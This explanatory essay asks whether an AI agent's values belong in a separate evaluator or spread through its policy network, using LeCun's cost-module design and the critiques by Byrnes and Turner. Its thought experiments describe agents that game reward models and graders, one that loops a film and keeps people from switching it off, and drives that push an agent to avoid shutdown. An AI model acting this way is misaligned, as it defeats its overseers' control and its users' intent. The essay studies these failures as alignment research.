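# Should an agent's values sit in a separate module from its planner?

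## What counts as a separate module for values

An AI agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a chess program, a self-driving car or a chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. Every useful agent favours some outcomes over others, and its designers must decide where in the system those preferences sit. They can build one part that proposes actions and another that scores them. They can instead train a single neural network to act well, in which case whatever the agent values is spread through the same weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) that produce its behaviour. They can also leave such a network unchanged and add a separate monitor.

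Researchers disagree about whether it is safer to separate an agent's values from its planner. Yann LeCun's proposed architecture for autonomous machines includes a dedicated cost module, while critics of such designs expect an agent that searches for high scores to find the module's mistakes. Part of the disagreement is verbal, because people use "separate" for several properties and often confuse what trained an agent with what runs inside it afterwards.

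A delivery robot has to carry a parcel across town by one of three routes. The park path takes 8 minutes and runs past a playground. The main road takes 11 minutes and has two busy crossings. The canal towpath takes 14 minutes and is nearly empty. The company that owns the robot wants quick deliveries but cares more that the robot does not hit anyone.

### The parts of an agent

A *policy* maps what an agent observes to what it does. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a survey of methods that train agents by trial and error, represents it as a function from the agent's internal state to an action. Today the policy is usually a neural network. A *world model* predicts what will happen after a given action; for the robot, this could be a street map with forecasts of foot traffic. A *planner* proposes or searches for actions or plans, often by running candidates through the world model.

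An agent can benefit from planning without running a planner when it acts. Murphy distinguishes decision-time planning, in which the agent searches over possible futures before each action, from background planning, in which simulated experience trains a policy that later responds without search. A robot trained by background planning may learn its habits from millions of simulated trips and then only react when it is on the street.

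*Reward* is a number that measures how well a learning agent is doing. In the simplest case, it comes from a fixed rule. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns 1 point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Nobody can write such a rule for a good poem or a helpful answer, so developers of language models train a *reward model*, a network that scores an agent's outputs and usually learns from human comparisons of them.

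A *critic*, or value function, is a learned estimate of the future reward to expect from a state or action. A reward model rates a trip once it is finished, whereas a critic can estimate halfway through how much reward the rest of the trip will bring. When the critic is only a small output layer on a network that also contains the policy, engineers call it a *value head*.

A *monitor* is outside the agent, watches its inputs, outputs, reasoning or internal activity, and can raise an alarm or block an action. An *evaluator* is anything that scores or vetoes states, plans or outputs, including reward models, critics, graders and monitors. *Spread-out values*, by contrast, are dispositions within an agent's policy network that steer its choices, with no part of the network dedicated to scoring.

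### From comparisons to scores, and from scores to plans

Most reward models rest on a statistical model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. People see a prompt $x$ and two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and mark the one they prefer. The model supposes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the gap between the scores fixes the probability of the choice:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

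Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under its scores, by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ averaged over all the comparisons. The network is typically a language model with one small added layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of a text into a single number.

Suppose the robot's owners compare many pairs of trips, and the resulting reward model gives the park path a score of 1, the main road 2 and the towpath 3. The formula then implies that people would prefer the towpath to the main road about 73% of the time and to the park path about 88% of the time. Scores of 101, 102 and 103 would imply the same percentages because, as Lambert points out, only the differences between scores matter. So this kind of reward model can rank three routes without indicating whether the best of them is acceptable.

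According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), developers fit a reward model to predict comparisons but then use it to train an agent, and this mismatch in objectives may lead to a worse policy.

A planner uses scores more directly. Murphy gives the rule for a planner that looks a fixed number of steps $d$ ahead:

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, R_0 + R_1 + \dots + R_d + V_{\text{end}} \;\big|\; p \,\big]$$

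Here $p$ is a candidate plan, a sequence of actions, and the planner uses the world model to predict the states that will follow from it. The planner adds up the rewards $R_0$ to $R_d$ along the way and $V_{\text{end}}$, the critic's estimate of everything beyond the horizon. The agent takes the first action of $p^*$, the plan with the highest expected total, then looks at the new state and plans again. For the robot with its three finished routes, the rule reduces to picking the largest of 1, 2 and 3. The planner contains no reference to playgrounds or crossings, which affect its choice only through the scores.

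### Degrees of separation

At one end of the scale, the system has no evaluator. Engineers could record human couriers for a year and train a network to copy them. The robot would take the towpath in the situations where the couriers took it, and no part of the system would ever have scored a route. A language model that has only learned to imitate example texts belongs here too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studies a borderline case, a family of methods that adjust a language model directly on human comparisons. These methods fit no reward model, but one can still compute an implicit reward from how far training has raised the probability of an output.

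The next kind of agent has an evaluator only during training. Chatbots trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback are usually of this kind. Rafailov and colleagues describe three stages of this training. Developers first train the language model on good answers, then fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. In the last stage, they subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of its starting version.

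Training can require several networks. With PPO, the algorithm used to train many early chatbots, Lambert counts four: the policy, the reward model, a frozen copy of the starting policy for the penalty, and a critic that is itself a full-sized language model. A later algorithm, GRPO, drops the critic and compares each answer's score with the average score of several answers to the same prompt. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) reports that most researchers and engineers deploy only the policy, and that trainers often do not save or release the critic. In the robot's case, a reward model would have scored thousands of practice trips, and the company would then have deleted it. The finished robot still tends to take the towpath. If the towpath floods, nothing re-scores the routes, and the robot's response depends on what its policy network has learned.

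A value head on a shared network is a further step along the scale, at least when the agent uses it while acting. The standard example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go from self-play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a version in which a single network reads a board position $s$ and returns $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f(s)$, where $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each move and $v$ estimates the result of the game. Before each move, the program simulates many continuations, favouring moves that have a high probability and a high average value but few visits so far. It then chooses its move according to how often the search visited each option. Training moves $v$ towards the actual result, which the rules of the game score as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win.

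AlphaGo, AlphaZero's ancestor, had one network for moves and another for values, and its successor AlphaGo Zero merged them, as *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recounts. The merged form became standard, and *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) describes the usual design as a shared trunk followed by a policy head and a value head. A robot built this way would have one network that suggests the park path as a likely choice and also estimates, at each imagined street corner, how well the trip will end. After searching with these estimates, the robot might avoid the park.

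An evaluator with its own weights, consulted at each decision, is more separate again. The chess program Stockfish, in the 2016 version that AlphaZero defeated, worked this way with no neural network. It described each position by a list of features that people had designed, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, multiplied each by a weight and added up the results. A search routine covering 70 million positions per second then looked for the line of play with the best score. (AlphaZero searched about 80,000.)

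Language models have an equivalent in best-of-N sampling. The model writes N answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat services often use related techniques. The procedure doesn't change the language model's weights. *Don't throw away your value model!* proposes another way to set up the same arrangement, in which developers keep the critic trained during PPO and use it to guide a search while the model writes. A robot that consults a scorer would list its three routes, get scores of 1, 2 and 3, and take the canal route. If the company replaced the scorer with one that gave faster routes better scores, the same planner would send the robot through the park right away.

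An outside monitor with a veto is at the far end of the range. Many chatbots run behind filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers; Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are one example. A monitor for the robot would check the chosen route and reject it if it used the park path during the hour when school ends. It would not need to rank routes, and it would not propose an alternative. But a monitor can start to act like a scorer. If the company lets the robot keep proposing routes until one passes, the monitor becomes part of a search, and its errors help determine which routes the robot takes.

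### Training time and decision time

This scale involves two questions that people often treat as one: whether an evaluator shaped the agent during training, and whether the finished agent consults an evaluator when it acts. The answer to one does not determine the answer to the other.

| System | An evaluator shaped it in training | It consults an evaluator when it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that copies human couriers | No | No |
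| Chatbot trained with human feedback | Yes | No |
| The same chatbot with best-of-N sampling | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero | Yes | Yes |
| Stockfish, 2016 version | No | Yes |
| Chatbot trained with human feedback, behind filters | Yes | Only for a veto |

A simple way to answer the second question is to delete the evaluator and see whether the agent's next action can change. AlphaZero would search differently without its value head, but an ordinary chatbot would behave the same because its reward model is used only during training. The claim that such a chatbot seeks high reward-model scores is therefore a hypothesis about what the policy learned, and inspecting the system's architecture cannot confirm it. Training may have instilled a habit of giving honest answers, answers that look good to raters, or some mixture. It could even have produced a scoring process inside the policy network that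 nobody designed.

The distinction also affects when an evaluator's mistakes cause harm. If an evaluator scores practice trips too generously, the robot learns bad habits that stay in its policy after the evaluator is gone, and only further training will remove them. If the robot uses a scorer on the street, a mistake in the scorer misdirects the trip in progress, and engineers can correct it by repairing the scorer alone. If the same scorer did both jobs, repairing it would not remove the bad habits already learned.

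Murphy writes that decision-time planning lets engineers train a world model on data with no rewards in it and then apply any reward function, which helps when goals or constraints change often. Murphy also writes that it is much slower than running a policy, since the agent has to search before every step. Combinations of the two are common.

### Weights, training and function

Two parts of an agent can be separate in at least three ways. They have separate weights when they share no network layers. They have separate training when each learns from its own data and objective. They have separate functions when one produces actions and the other produces scores, even if they share hardware or a network.

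Weights can be separate to different degrees. In *Analyzing the Sensitivity to Policy-Value Decoupling in Deep Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Nafi, Ali and Hsu built four versions of the same game-playing agent from a network with 15 convolutional (image-processing) layers. In one version, the policy and the critic shared all 15 layers and differed only in their heads. In the others, they shared the first 10, the first 5 or none. An engineer could reasonably say that the critic is separate in the version that shares 10 layers, or that it isn't.

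Some familiar systems have a value module that is separate in one sense but not in another. AlphaZero's value head has a separate function, but it shares most of its weights with the policy and is trained with it under one joint objective. PPO's critic has its own weights, but its training is not separate, because its targets come from the policy's latest outputs and change whenever the policy does. A reward model normally learns from a fixed set of comparisons before the policy's training starts, so it is separate in all three senses, although both networks often start from the same pretrained language model and may share its blind spots. Developers can also prompt a language model to judge answers, which Lambert classes under generative reward models. If the judge is a second copy of the model that wrote the answers, the two roles differ only in their prompts.

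Separate evaluators can have a common origin. Lambert notes that OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, set the standard of starting the critic as a copy of the reward model. An error in the reward model could then pass to the critic before training began.

### Three tests for comparing designs

A design has *stability under optimization* if the true quality of the chosen actions rises or holds steady as selection pressure grows. Pressure grows when a planner compares more candidates, or when training pushes a policy further from its starting point. The failure to look for is over-optimization, in which the evaluator's score keeps rising while true quality falls. One common explanation, given by Rafailov and colleagues, is that a policy in training produces answers that are out of distribution for the reward model, meaning unlike the examples it learned from, and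 the reward model may score some poor answers highly. A small error in the robot's scorer probably does no harm when the planner compares three routes, but a search over three million may well find a strange detour on which the scorer is badly wrong.

*Ease of inspection* is how easily a person can find out what an agent will favour before it acts. The 2016 Stockfish is easy to inspect because anyone can read the weight it gives to a trapped piece. A learned reward model is harder to inspect. Engineers can feed it invented routes and compare the scores, but the scores come without reasons. When values are spread through the policy, there is no scoring part to query, so an inspector has to study the policy's behaviour or its internal activity.

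*Resistance to gaming* is how hard it is to win unearned approval. The agent, a user, or an outside attacker could do this by feeding the evaluator misleading input or by altering the evaluator itself. For example, a robot whose scorer estimates crowding from the camera could learn in training to point the camera at a wall. This differs from over-optimization, in which a planner can find a scorer's error by chance even when its choices don't affect the scorer's input. The tests can also conflict. Publishing a list of scoring rules makes the rules easy to inspect but also makes them easier to game.

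## The case for a separate evaluator

The best-known proposal for putting an agent's values in a separate module is *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. It describes an agent that predicts the results of its actions, scores those predictions with a cost module, and carries out the plan with the lowest cost. It is a position paper that gives reasons for the design but reports no experiments.

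### LeCun's cost module

The design has six modules. *Perception* uses sensor readings to estimate the state of the world as a long list of internal variables. The *world model* predicts how that state will change, and the *actor* is the planner. A *short-term memory* records states and their costs, and a *configurator* adjusts the other modules to suit the task. The *cost* module reads a state and returns one number, which LeCun describes as the agent's discomfort. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so the agent tries to minimize it.

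The cost of a state $s$ has two parts:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

The terms $IC_i$ make up the *intrinsic cost*, which engineers hard-wire and later training does not change. For a walking robot, LeCun suggests terms that fall when the robot stands up or has a full battery, and rise when it gets close to a fire. He also suggests social terms, which would make human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. The terms $TC_j$ make up the *trainable critic*, which estimates future intrinsic cost. The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$, and can change them to focus the agent on a particular subgoal.

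LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable in order to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". The critic keeps learning. In the simplest version, training takes a past state from memory, looks up the intrinsic cost that followed a little later, and adjusts the critic to shrink the squared error

$$\lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \rVert^2$$

The delivery robot's critic could learn in this way that turning towards the playground often comes before a near miss. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), lecture notes that cover the proposal, describes culture, norms and other people as influencing the agent through changes in its critic. This leaves only the basic drives fixed, so the agent has to learn much of what most people would call its values.

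When the agent plans, it runs a loop that control engineers call model-predictive control:

1. Perception estimates the current state.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. The cost module scores each predicted state, and the sum $F = \sum_t C(s_t)$ is the cost of the plan.
5. The actor looks for a plan with a lower cost, repeating steps 2 to 4 as often as necessary.
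6. The agent carries out the first action, or the first few, and starts again from a new observation.
7. The memory stores the states and their costs, which later serve to train the critic.

LeCun assumes that every module is differentiable. The actor can therefore calculate how a small change to each action would affect the total cost, and use the result to improve a plan without trying alternatives at random.

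In the lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), LeCun divided the cost into a task objective, which measures the distance from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which he defined as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The task cost applies to the final state and the guardrail costs $G_k$ apply to every predicted state on the way:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \Big[\, C_{\text{task}}(s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_k G_k(s_t) \Big], \qquad s_{t+1} = \text{Pred}(s_t, a_t)$$

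Suppose the delivery robot's task penalty is the trip time in minutes, and its guardrails add 10 for the playground, 4 for the busy crossings and nothing for the towpath.

| Route | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total | Total if time counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park path | 8 | 10 | 18 | 34 |
| Main road | 11 | 4 | 15 | 37 |
| Canal towpath | 14 | 0 | 14 | 42 |

The robot normally takes the towpath. If the company marks a parcel as urgent and triples the weight on time, the same planner sends the robot past the playground. The guardrail hasn't changed, but the task now outweighs it. LeCun warns of a similar danger, that complex modulation of the intrinsic cost could make an agent's drives hard to control, including its safety guardrails. He suggests that the configurator should only change the weights, but in this example changing one weight was enough to override the guardrail.

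LeCun prefers objectives to programmed behaviour because an objective takes less work to write than a complete behaviour takes to design, and because an agent with an objective can find a new way to meet it when conditions change. If the towpath floods, for example, the robot's world model predicts a bad outcome there and the planner picks another route.

He objects that developers can adjust a language model's behaviour only by further training, and he wants systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In the 2024 lecture he supports this with a formula. If each token (a word or part of a word) has a probability $e$ of making the answer incorrect, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. With an error rate of 1%, that is about 37% for 100 tokens and under 1% for 500. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that no later token can correct an earlier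 one, which is false of a model that checks its work. It is a poor guide to current models, but the argument for guardrails does not depend on it.

The design's protection also has a gap. Planning is slow, so LeCun includes a faster mode in which a policy network acts directly, without using the world model or the cost module. The agent trains this network to copy plans from its slower search. When the fast network is in control, the agent is like a chatbot whose reward model was used only during training. It stays within the guardrails only as far as it has learned to copy plans that did.

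LeCun still defends this architecture. The slides for his April 2026 lecture at Brown University, *World Models* (2026), cite the 2022 paper as the long-term vision of his company, AMI Labs, and again place a task cost at the end of a plan and guardrail costs along the way. He contrasted agents that map each state directly to an action, which is how he thinks agents based on language models work, with agents that predict the consequences of possible actions and search for those that accomplish the task. According to the university's report, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told the audience that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this "might be dangerous".

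In practice, the contrast between language models and LeCun's design is less sharp. In an interview, LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun described language models that use a form of best-of-N sampling. These already have a separate evaluator, though he no longer counts them as pure language models. The working robots in his Brown slides test only part of his scheme. In the diagram of DINO-World Model, a system for robot planning, the planner minimizes the distance between the predicted final state and a target state. The diagram includes no guardrail costs, so the system's results are evidence about planning, not safety.

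### Learning what to achieve separately from how

It is hard to write down a cost term for a helpful answer or a considerate delivery. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed learning the evaluator from people instead of hard-wiring it. In this research programme, which began at DeepMind, a reward model learns what to achieve from a user's feedback, and the agent learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning.

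In principle, a suitable reward function exists if at least one history (a sequence of actions and observations) is acceptable. A function that rewards only acceptable histories makes acceptable behaviour optimal. This proof gives no method for finding the function, so Leike and colleagues base their programme on the assumptions that a network can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

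They support the second assumption with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point on a map exactly once can take a very long time, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip. Similarly, a customer who could never plan a day of deliveries can tell whether the parcel arrived intact. If the assumption holds, people can train agents to do things that they cannot do themselves. They also don't have to work out which of the agent's many actions led to a good result, because the reinforcement learning algorithm does that.

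The assumption is weaker for work that is hard to judge. Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel, where the user would have to read a whole book for each piece of feedback. Their remedy is recursive reward modelling, in which developers first train simpler agents to summarize a plot or check the grammar, and these agents then help the user judge the novel. In theory, this could repeat over many rounds, with each generation of agents helping to evaluate the next. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small errors in one round would grow in later ones.

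### The claimed gains

Separation lets people change an agent's goals without retraining its planner, an advantage Murphy also noted. In the interview with Manyika, LeCun extends the claim to situations the agent has never faced. Leike and colleagues expect a similar benefit when an agent plans with a learned reward model, because the agent can work out the consequences of a change inside its world model instead of rediscovering them by acting.

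A separate evaluator saves some retraining, but not all of it, because a critic that learned to predict the old costs stays wrong until it has learned the new ones. Suppose the delivery company starts to care about cyclists on the towpath. The robot's planner immediately accounts for the cyclists it predicts in the next minute or two, but the critic's estimate of everything after that still reflects the old cost. Any fast policy that the robot trained on its earlier plans is also out of date.

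People can also audit the scores. Leike and colleagues argue that a separate reward model lets developers "split trust in the reward model from trust in the policy". They reproduce a check from an experiment on nine Atari games, in which researchers compared reward models learned from human preferences with the true game scores. The two agreed well in games such as Beamrider and Q*bert, and poorly in others, including Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. The check exposed the bad reward models, but it relied on a true score, and reward modelling is meant for tasks that have none. For those tasks, developers can only test the reward model against more human feedback.

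LeCun's design allows a further check, because the agent has an explicit plan before it acts. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an essay on the 2022 paper, suggests that engineers could inspect the predicted states and stop any plan that contains a catastrophe. To do this, they would have to decode the world model's internal variables, and the modules would have to keep to their roles. The essay warns that training might lead the world model or the configurator to develop a hidden policy of its own. An agent that has only been trained with a reward model can also fail to learn what that model rewards, even if the model is right. Leike and colleagues call this problem the reward-result gap.

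The greatest benefit of a separate evaluator would be values that don't change as the agent becomes more capable. Developers could then set an agent's goals while it was still weak and give it a better planner later. Leike and colleagues list being able to plug in a more capable agent as an advantage of their method, and LeCun's immutable cost has the same purpose.

But a scoring function can stay the same while the behaviour it leads to changes, because a stronger planner reaches states that a weaker one never did. The two proposals conflict on whether to freeze the evaluator. LeCun freezes the intrinsic cost to stop it from drifting, but this also preserves its errors. Leike and colleagues report that agents learn to exploit frozen reward models, and they recommend collecting new feedback while the agent trains so that people can close the loopholes it finds. They call such exploitation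 "possibly the greatest weakness" of their approach.

### Byrnes's critique

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on agents of this type, has made the most detailed objection to LeCun's design. He objects to what goes inside the cost module, not to the separation itself. In a discussion of his critique, he points out that it helps to know that the world model and the value function are different data structures, where each one is, and how it learns.

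In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Byrnes collects everything specific in the 2022 paper about the intrinsic cost. The material fills a few paragraphs, with no pseudocode and no detailed argument that an agent with that intrinsic cost would be kind or controllable. Byrnes thinks no one yet knows how to write an intrinsic cost that gives strong reason to expect an agent that is both controllable and able to do difficult work, such as scientific research.

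Some of the drives LeCun mentions could make matters worse. An agent that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging. Agents that avoid pain or seek novelty have similar reasons to control their circumstances. Designers could leave these drives out, but Byrnes thinks an agent may need curiosity to learn at all. He also thinks that even a goal such as designing a better solar cell creates some incentive to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The social drives would have to outweigh these incentives, and Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write those drives.

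Since LeCun does not explain how a cost term would detect joy or pain, Byrnes constructs a version that an engineer might try. A robot moves about at random and records video. People then rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether nearby humans are feeling joy, whether the robot is in human company, whether a human is praising it, and whether a human is in pain. A weighted sum gives the score:

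$$S = w_1 q_1 + w_2 q_2 + w_3 q_3 + w_4 q_4 - w_5 q_5$$

Engineers train a network to predict $S$ from video, freeze it, and install it in the intrinsic cost, where a high predicted $S$ counts as a low cost.

Even if the network predicted the ratings perfectly, the ratings might reward the wrong thing. Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin, so that they thank it continually. These people are with the AI, praise it, appear joyful and feel no pain, so the scene could get the highest rating on every question.

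But the network will not predict perfectly, and Byrnes argues that the design has to generalize out of distribution twice. The score model must extend from the frames that people labelled to everything the agent will ever perceive. The critic must extend from the intrinsic costs the agent has experienced to the costs of plans nobody has carried out. Both tasks are harder than the usual problem of unfamiliar data, because an agent searching for low-cost plans is also searching for states that the score model or the critic wrongly rates as good.

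Byrnes illustrates the first problem with an AI that makes films. Watching films of happy people lowers the AI's cost, because the score model responds to happy faces on a screen much as it does to happy people in a room. The critic learns from this to expect a low cost from watching films, and the planner then proposes making some. While editing, the AI tries different settings and finds that a certain visual texture, meaningless to a human viewer, pushes the score far above anything it has seen before. It now has a reason to play that film on a loop and to prevent people from turning it off.

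With equal weights, no frame that people labelled could have scored more than 39 (four tens minus one), but a network could still give a strange input a score of 60. Engineers could cap the output at 39. The film would then score no higher than the best real scene, though it might still be much easier to obtain. Making the cost module immutable does not help, because the AI in the story never tampers with it and only chooses its input.

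The second problem can arise without a camera. An agent that can invent new technology can consider plans unlike anything in its past. If the critic happens to rate one strange plan as extraordinarily good, a thorough search will tend to find that plan, and it will look like a brilliant idea to the agent.

Byrnes calls these thought experiments toy examples. In the comments he claims that an agent built on the paper's vague suggestions would almost certainly want to kill people. He also makes the weaker claim that nobody has proposed an intrinsic cost that gives strong reason to believe otherwise. The film-maker example supports the weaker claim much better, because it shows how a plausible cost module could fail but not how often one would. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari result that shows the basic mechanism is real. An agent trained against a frozen reward model earned ever higher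 scores from the model while its actual game score collapsed.

### Replies to the critique

Readers of Byrnes's post replied that the cost module takes its input from perception and the world model, not from video, and the 2022 paper supports this reading. If the internal variables represent "a film of happy people" differently from "happy people in the room", a cost term could score the two differently, and odd textures might never reach it.

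Byrnes accepts that this could make the score model's task easier, but doubts that it would remove the problem. The critic's task would stay the same. Labelling may become harder, because people would have to rate lists of numbers that reflect how the AI thinks about a scene. In Byrnes's example, a person feels physically well but is psychologically distressed. The right label could depend on which of the two the AI is thinking about, and the labellers would have to work that out from the numbers.

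Another difficulty he raises is that the world model keeps learning, so its internal variables can change meaning, while the intrinsic cost that takes them as input must stay the same. Suppose the robot's 17th variable stands for "child nearby" when engineers write the guardrail. If further training turns it into a measure of shade, the unchanged guardrail will respond to shade and no longer protect children.

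One commenter answered that the world model could learn slowly enough for the cost module, and people's understanding of the system, to keep up. The commenter thought that the world model's higher levels might have to stay nearly constant for five years at a time. This would protect the guardrail but give up the quick learning about the world that LeCun designed the architecture to provide. The commenter also suggested training separate networks to translate the internal variables into text, but admitted to not knowing how to start that training.

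Others have tried to repair the design by adding parts. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), named after LeCun's planned type of world model, proposes an "Altruism Controller" that would record how much social and self-interested drives usually contribute to the agent's plans in each context. If self-interest contributed unusually heavily to a plan, or if the situation was entirely new, the controller would make the agent reconsider at a higher level or reconfigure its actor. The post also proposes adding components to the critic to judge whether plans meet human standards in ethics, science and other disciplines.

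The post concedes that the controller could fail, that the robot could tamper with it, and that people don't agree on the standards. Byrnes replied that he would not know what code to write even if only one person's opinions counted. The controller might also miss the film-maker, because the fault there is in the social score, so a plan to make more films would look unusually altruistic. Only the check for new situations could catch the plan.

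That check resembles a more general remedy, penalizing plans that take the agent into unfamiliar territory. Byrnes sees some promise in this but expects the obvious versions to cripple the agent's ability to learn and invent. LeCun's planner can already account for uncertainty by minimizing a combination of the average cost and its variance. That would stop the film-maker only if the agent were uncertain about the film's score, and a frozen network can return a wrong score with no indication of uncertainty. Leike and colleagues suggest that an agent should defer to a human when its reward model is uncertain, but in 2018 they judged that the available uncertainty estimates were not good enough for unfamiliar states.

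LeCun's later examples point to a more modest cost module. In a LinkedIn post that The Decoder quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity*, he lists broad guardrails such as empathy and subservience to humans, but also many simple rules, including "Don't run people over" and a rule against swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. Engineers can test narrow rules like these far more easily than a score for human joy. But the rules still depend on a learned module to recognize people, and they cover only the dangers that someone has thought of.

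Narrow rules would also be stronger as prohibitions than as penalties. Leike and colleagues point out that a large later reward can outweigh a penalty, so blocking an action can be more effective than discouraging it. If the delivery robot's guardrail had blocked the park path, the urgent parcel would have gone by the main road. The main drawback they see is the extra burden on people, who have to understand which actions can lead to unacceptable outcomes.

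## The case for values spread through one network

Byrnes accepts a separate cost module and asks what could safely go inside it. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, thinks the problem starts earlier, when designers aim for an agent whose purpose is to find plans that an evaluator will score highly. In three essays from late 2022, he argues that such an agent will search for the evaluator's mistakes, and that designers should instead train agents to care directly about the outcome they want. The last essay, *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (2022), describes what caring directly might involve. The essays rely on thought experiments and a few lines of illustrative code rather than empirical tests, and much of the best criticism is in the discussions below them.

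Turner warns against an agent he calls a *grader-optimizer*, whose main aim is to find plans that a grader (his word for an evaluator) scores highly. Someone can compare plans without being a grader-optimizer, as a man does when he thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun. He would be one if his only goal in life were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as the most fun. The grader can be a simple formula or a model of some person's judgement. The agent can get an undeserved score without tampering with the grader, as the film-making AI does in Byrnes's example.

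### The two children

Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to stop goofing off at school and take his education seriously, and who can change him in one of two ways. *Evaluation-child* cares intensely about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. *Value-child* cares about working hard and behaving well.

Each day, evaluation-child thinks up plans and uses a mental model of his mother to rate each one for hard work and good behaviour. He follows the plan with the highest total of the two ratings. Value-child predicts what each plan would lead to and discards those in which he slacks off. At first, the two boys behave much the same.

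As evaluation-child gets smarter, he learns more about how his mother judges plans. She has a crush on his gym teacher, so his model of her gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep him near the gym, and he puts a little less effort into his schoolwork. Later he works out her evaluation procedure in detail and discovers that if he draws certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, the model returns 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. He cares only about the rating, so he draws the scribbles. Value-child may become just as clever, but a plan that involves no work doesn't appeal to him.

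The mother got exactly the motive she chose in both cases, so evaluation-child's behaviour is not a failure of upbringing. But the story assumes that she can install the value she has in mind, and critics of the essays focus on that assumption.

### The argument in six premises

Turner doesn't set out his case as a numbered list, but it needs roughly these premises:

1. A grader-optimizer has a reason to find any plan that its grader scores highly, including bad plans that fool the grader.
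2. People will not build a grader that is secure against a capable agent searching for its mistakes.
3. An agent can value an outcome directly and plan for it without aiming at high scores.
4. Such values do not need to be right in every situation, because the agent does not search for the situations in which they go wrong.
5. An agent that can think about its own thinking will try to avoid fooling itself.
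6. Training can give an agent the values that its designers intend.

The first two claims imply that a capable grader-optimizer will eventually exploit its grader. The next three describe an alternative that has no incentive to do so. The essays discuss the sixth only briefly, although the advice to build an agent like value-child is useless without it.

Turner's argument concerns what a finished agent aims at, and he explicitly exempts the use of grades in training. To make a diamond-seeking agent, he suggests taking a pretrained model and rewarding it for collecting diamonds. His argument therefore applies to a chatbot trained with a reward model only if the chatbot learned to pursue the reward model's scores.

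### Whether a grader can be secure

Turner is pessimistic about graders because of the optimizer's curse. The option that scores best tends to be one whose score is too high, and this tendency grows as an agent compares more options. He notices that simple goals don't seem to help. If a superintelligent planner could choose among all the plans it might carry out in the real world, it could exploit a grader for planting flowers or moving a single strawberry as easily as a grader for human values.

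One of Turner's examples is a very careful grader, a group of enhanced humans who think for 5,000 years about how many diamonds a plan would produce and then write down a number. There are so many possible plans that one of them is probably a sequence of commands that would impair these people's thinking and make them stop early and write down an enormous number. Turner estimates a chance of about 95% that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the agent. These are personal estimates that he doesn't derive from data.

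Turner also rejects some obvious fixes. Leike and colleagues rely on good behaviour being easier to evaluate than to produce, but Turner thinks this stops being true when the agent knows how the grader works and designs plans to defeat it. Capping the score at 1 does not help if many bad plans also score 1. Choosing at random among plans above some threshold could still select a disastrous one.

A reader pointed out that no plan can fool a grader that gives a score of 1 for sitting in a chair and chewing bubble gum in one exact way, and 0 for everything else. Turner agreed, and restricted his claim to agents that are supposed to find good plans that people could not have specified themselves. The restricted claim doesn't cover a delivery robot that picks from a short list of approved routes, but it does cover one whose grader has to score any route the robot invents.

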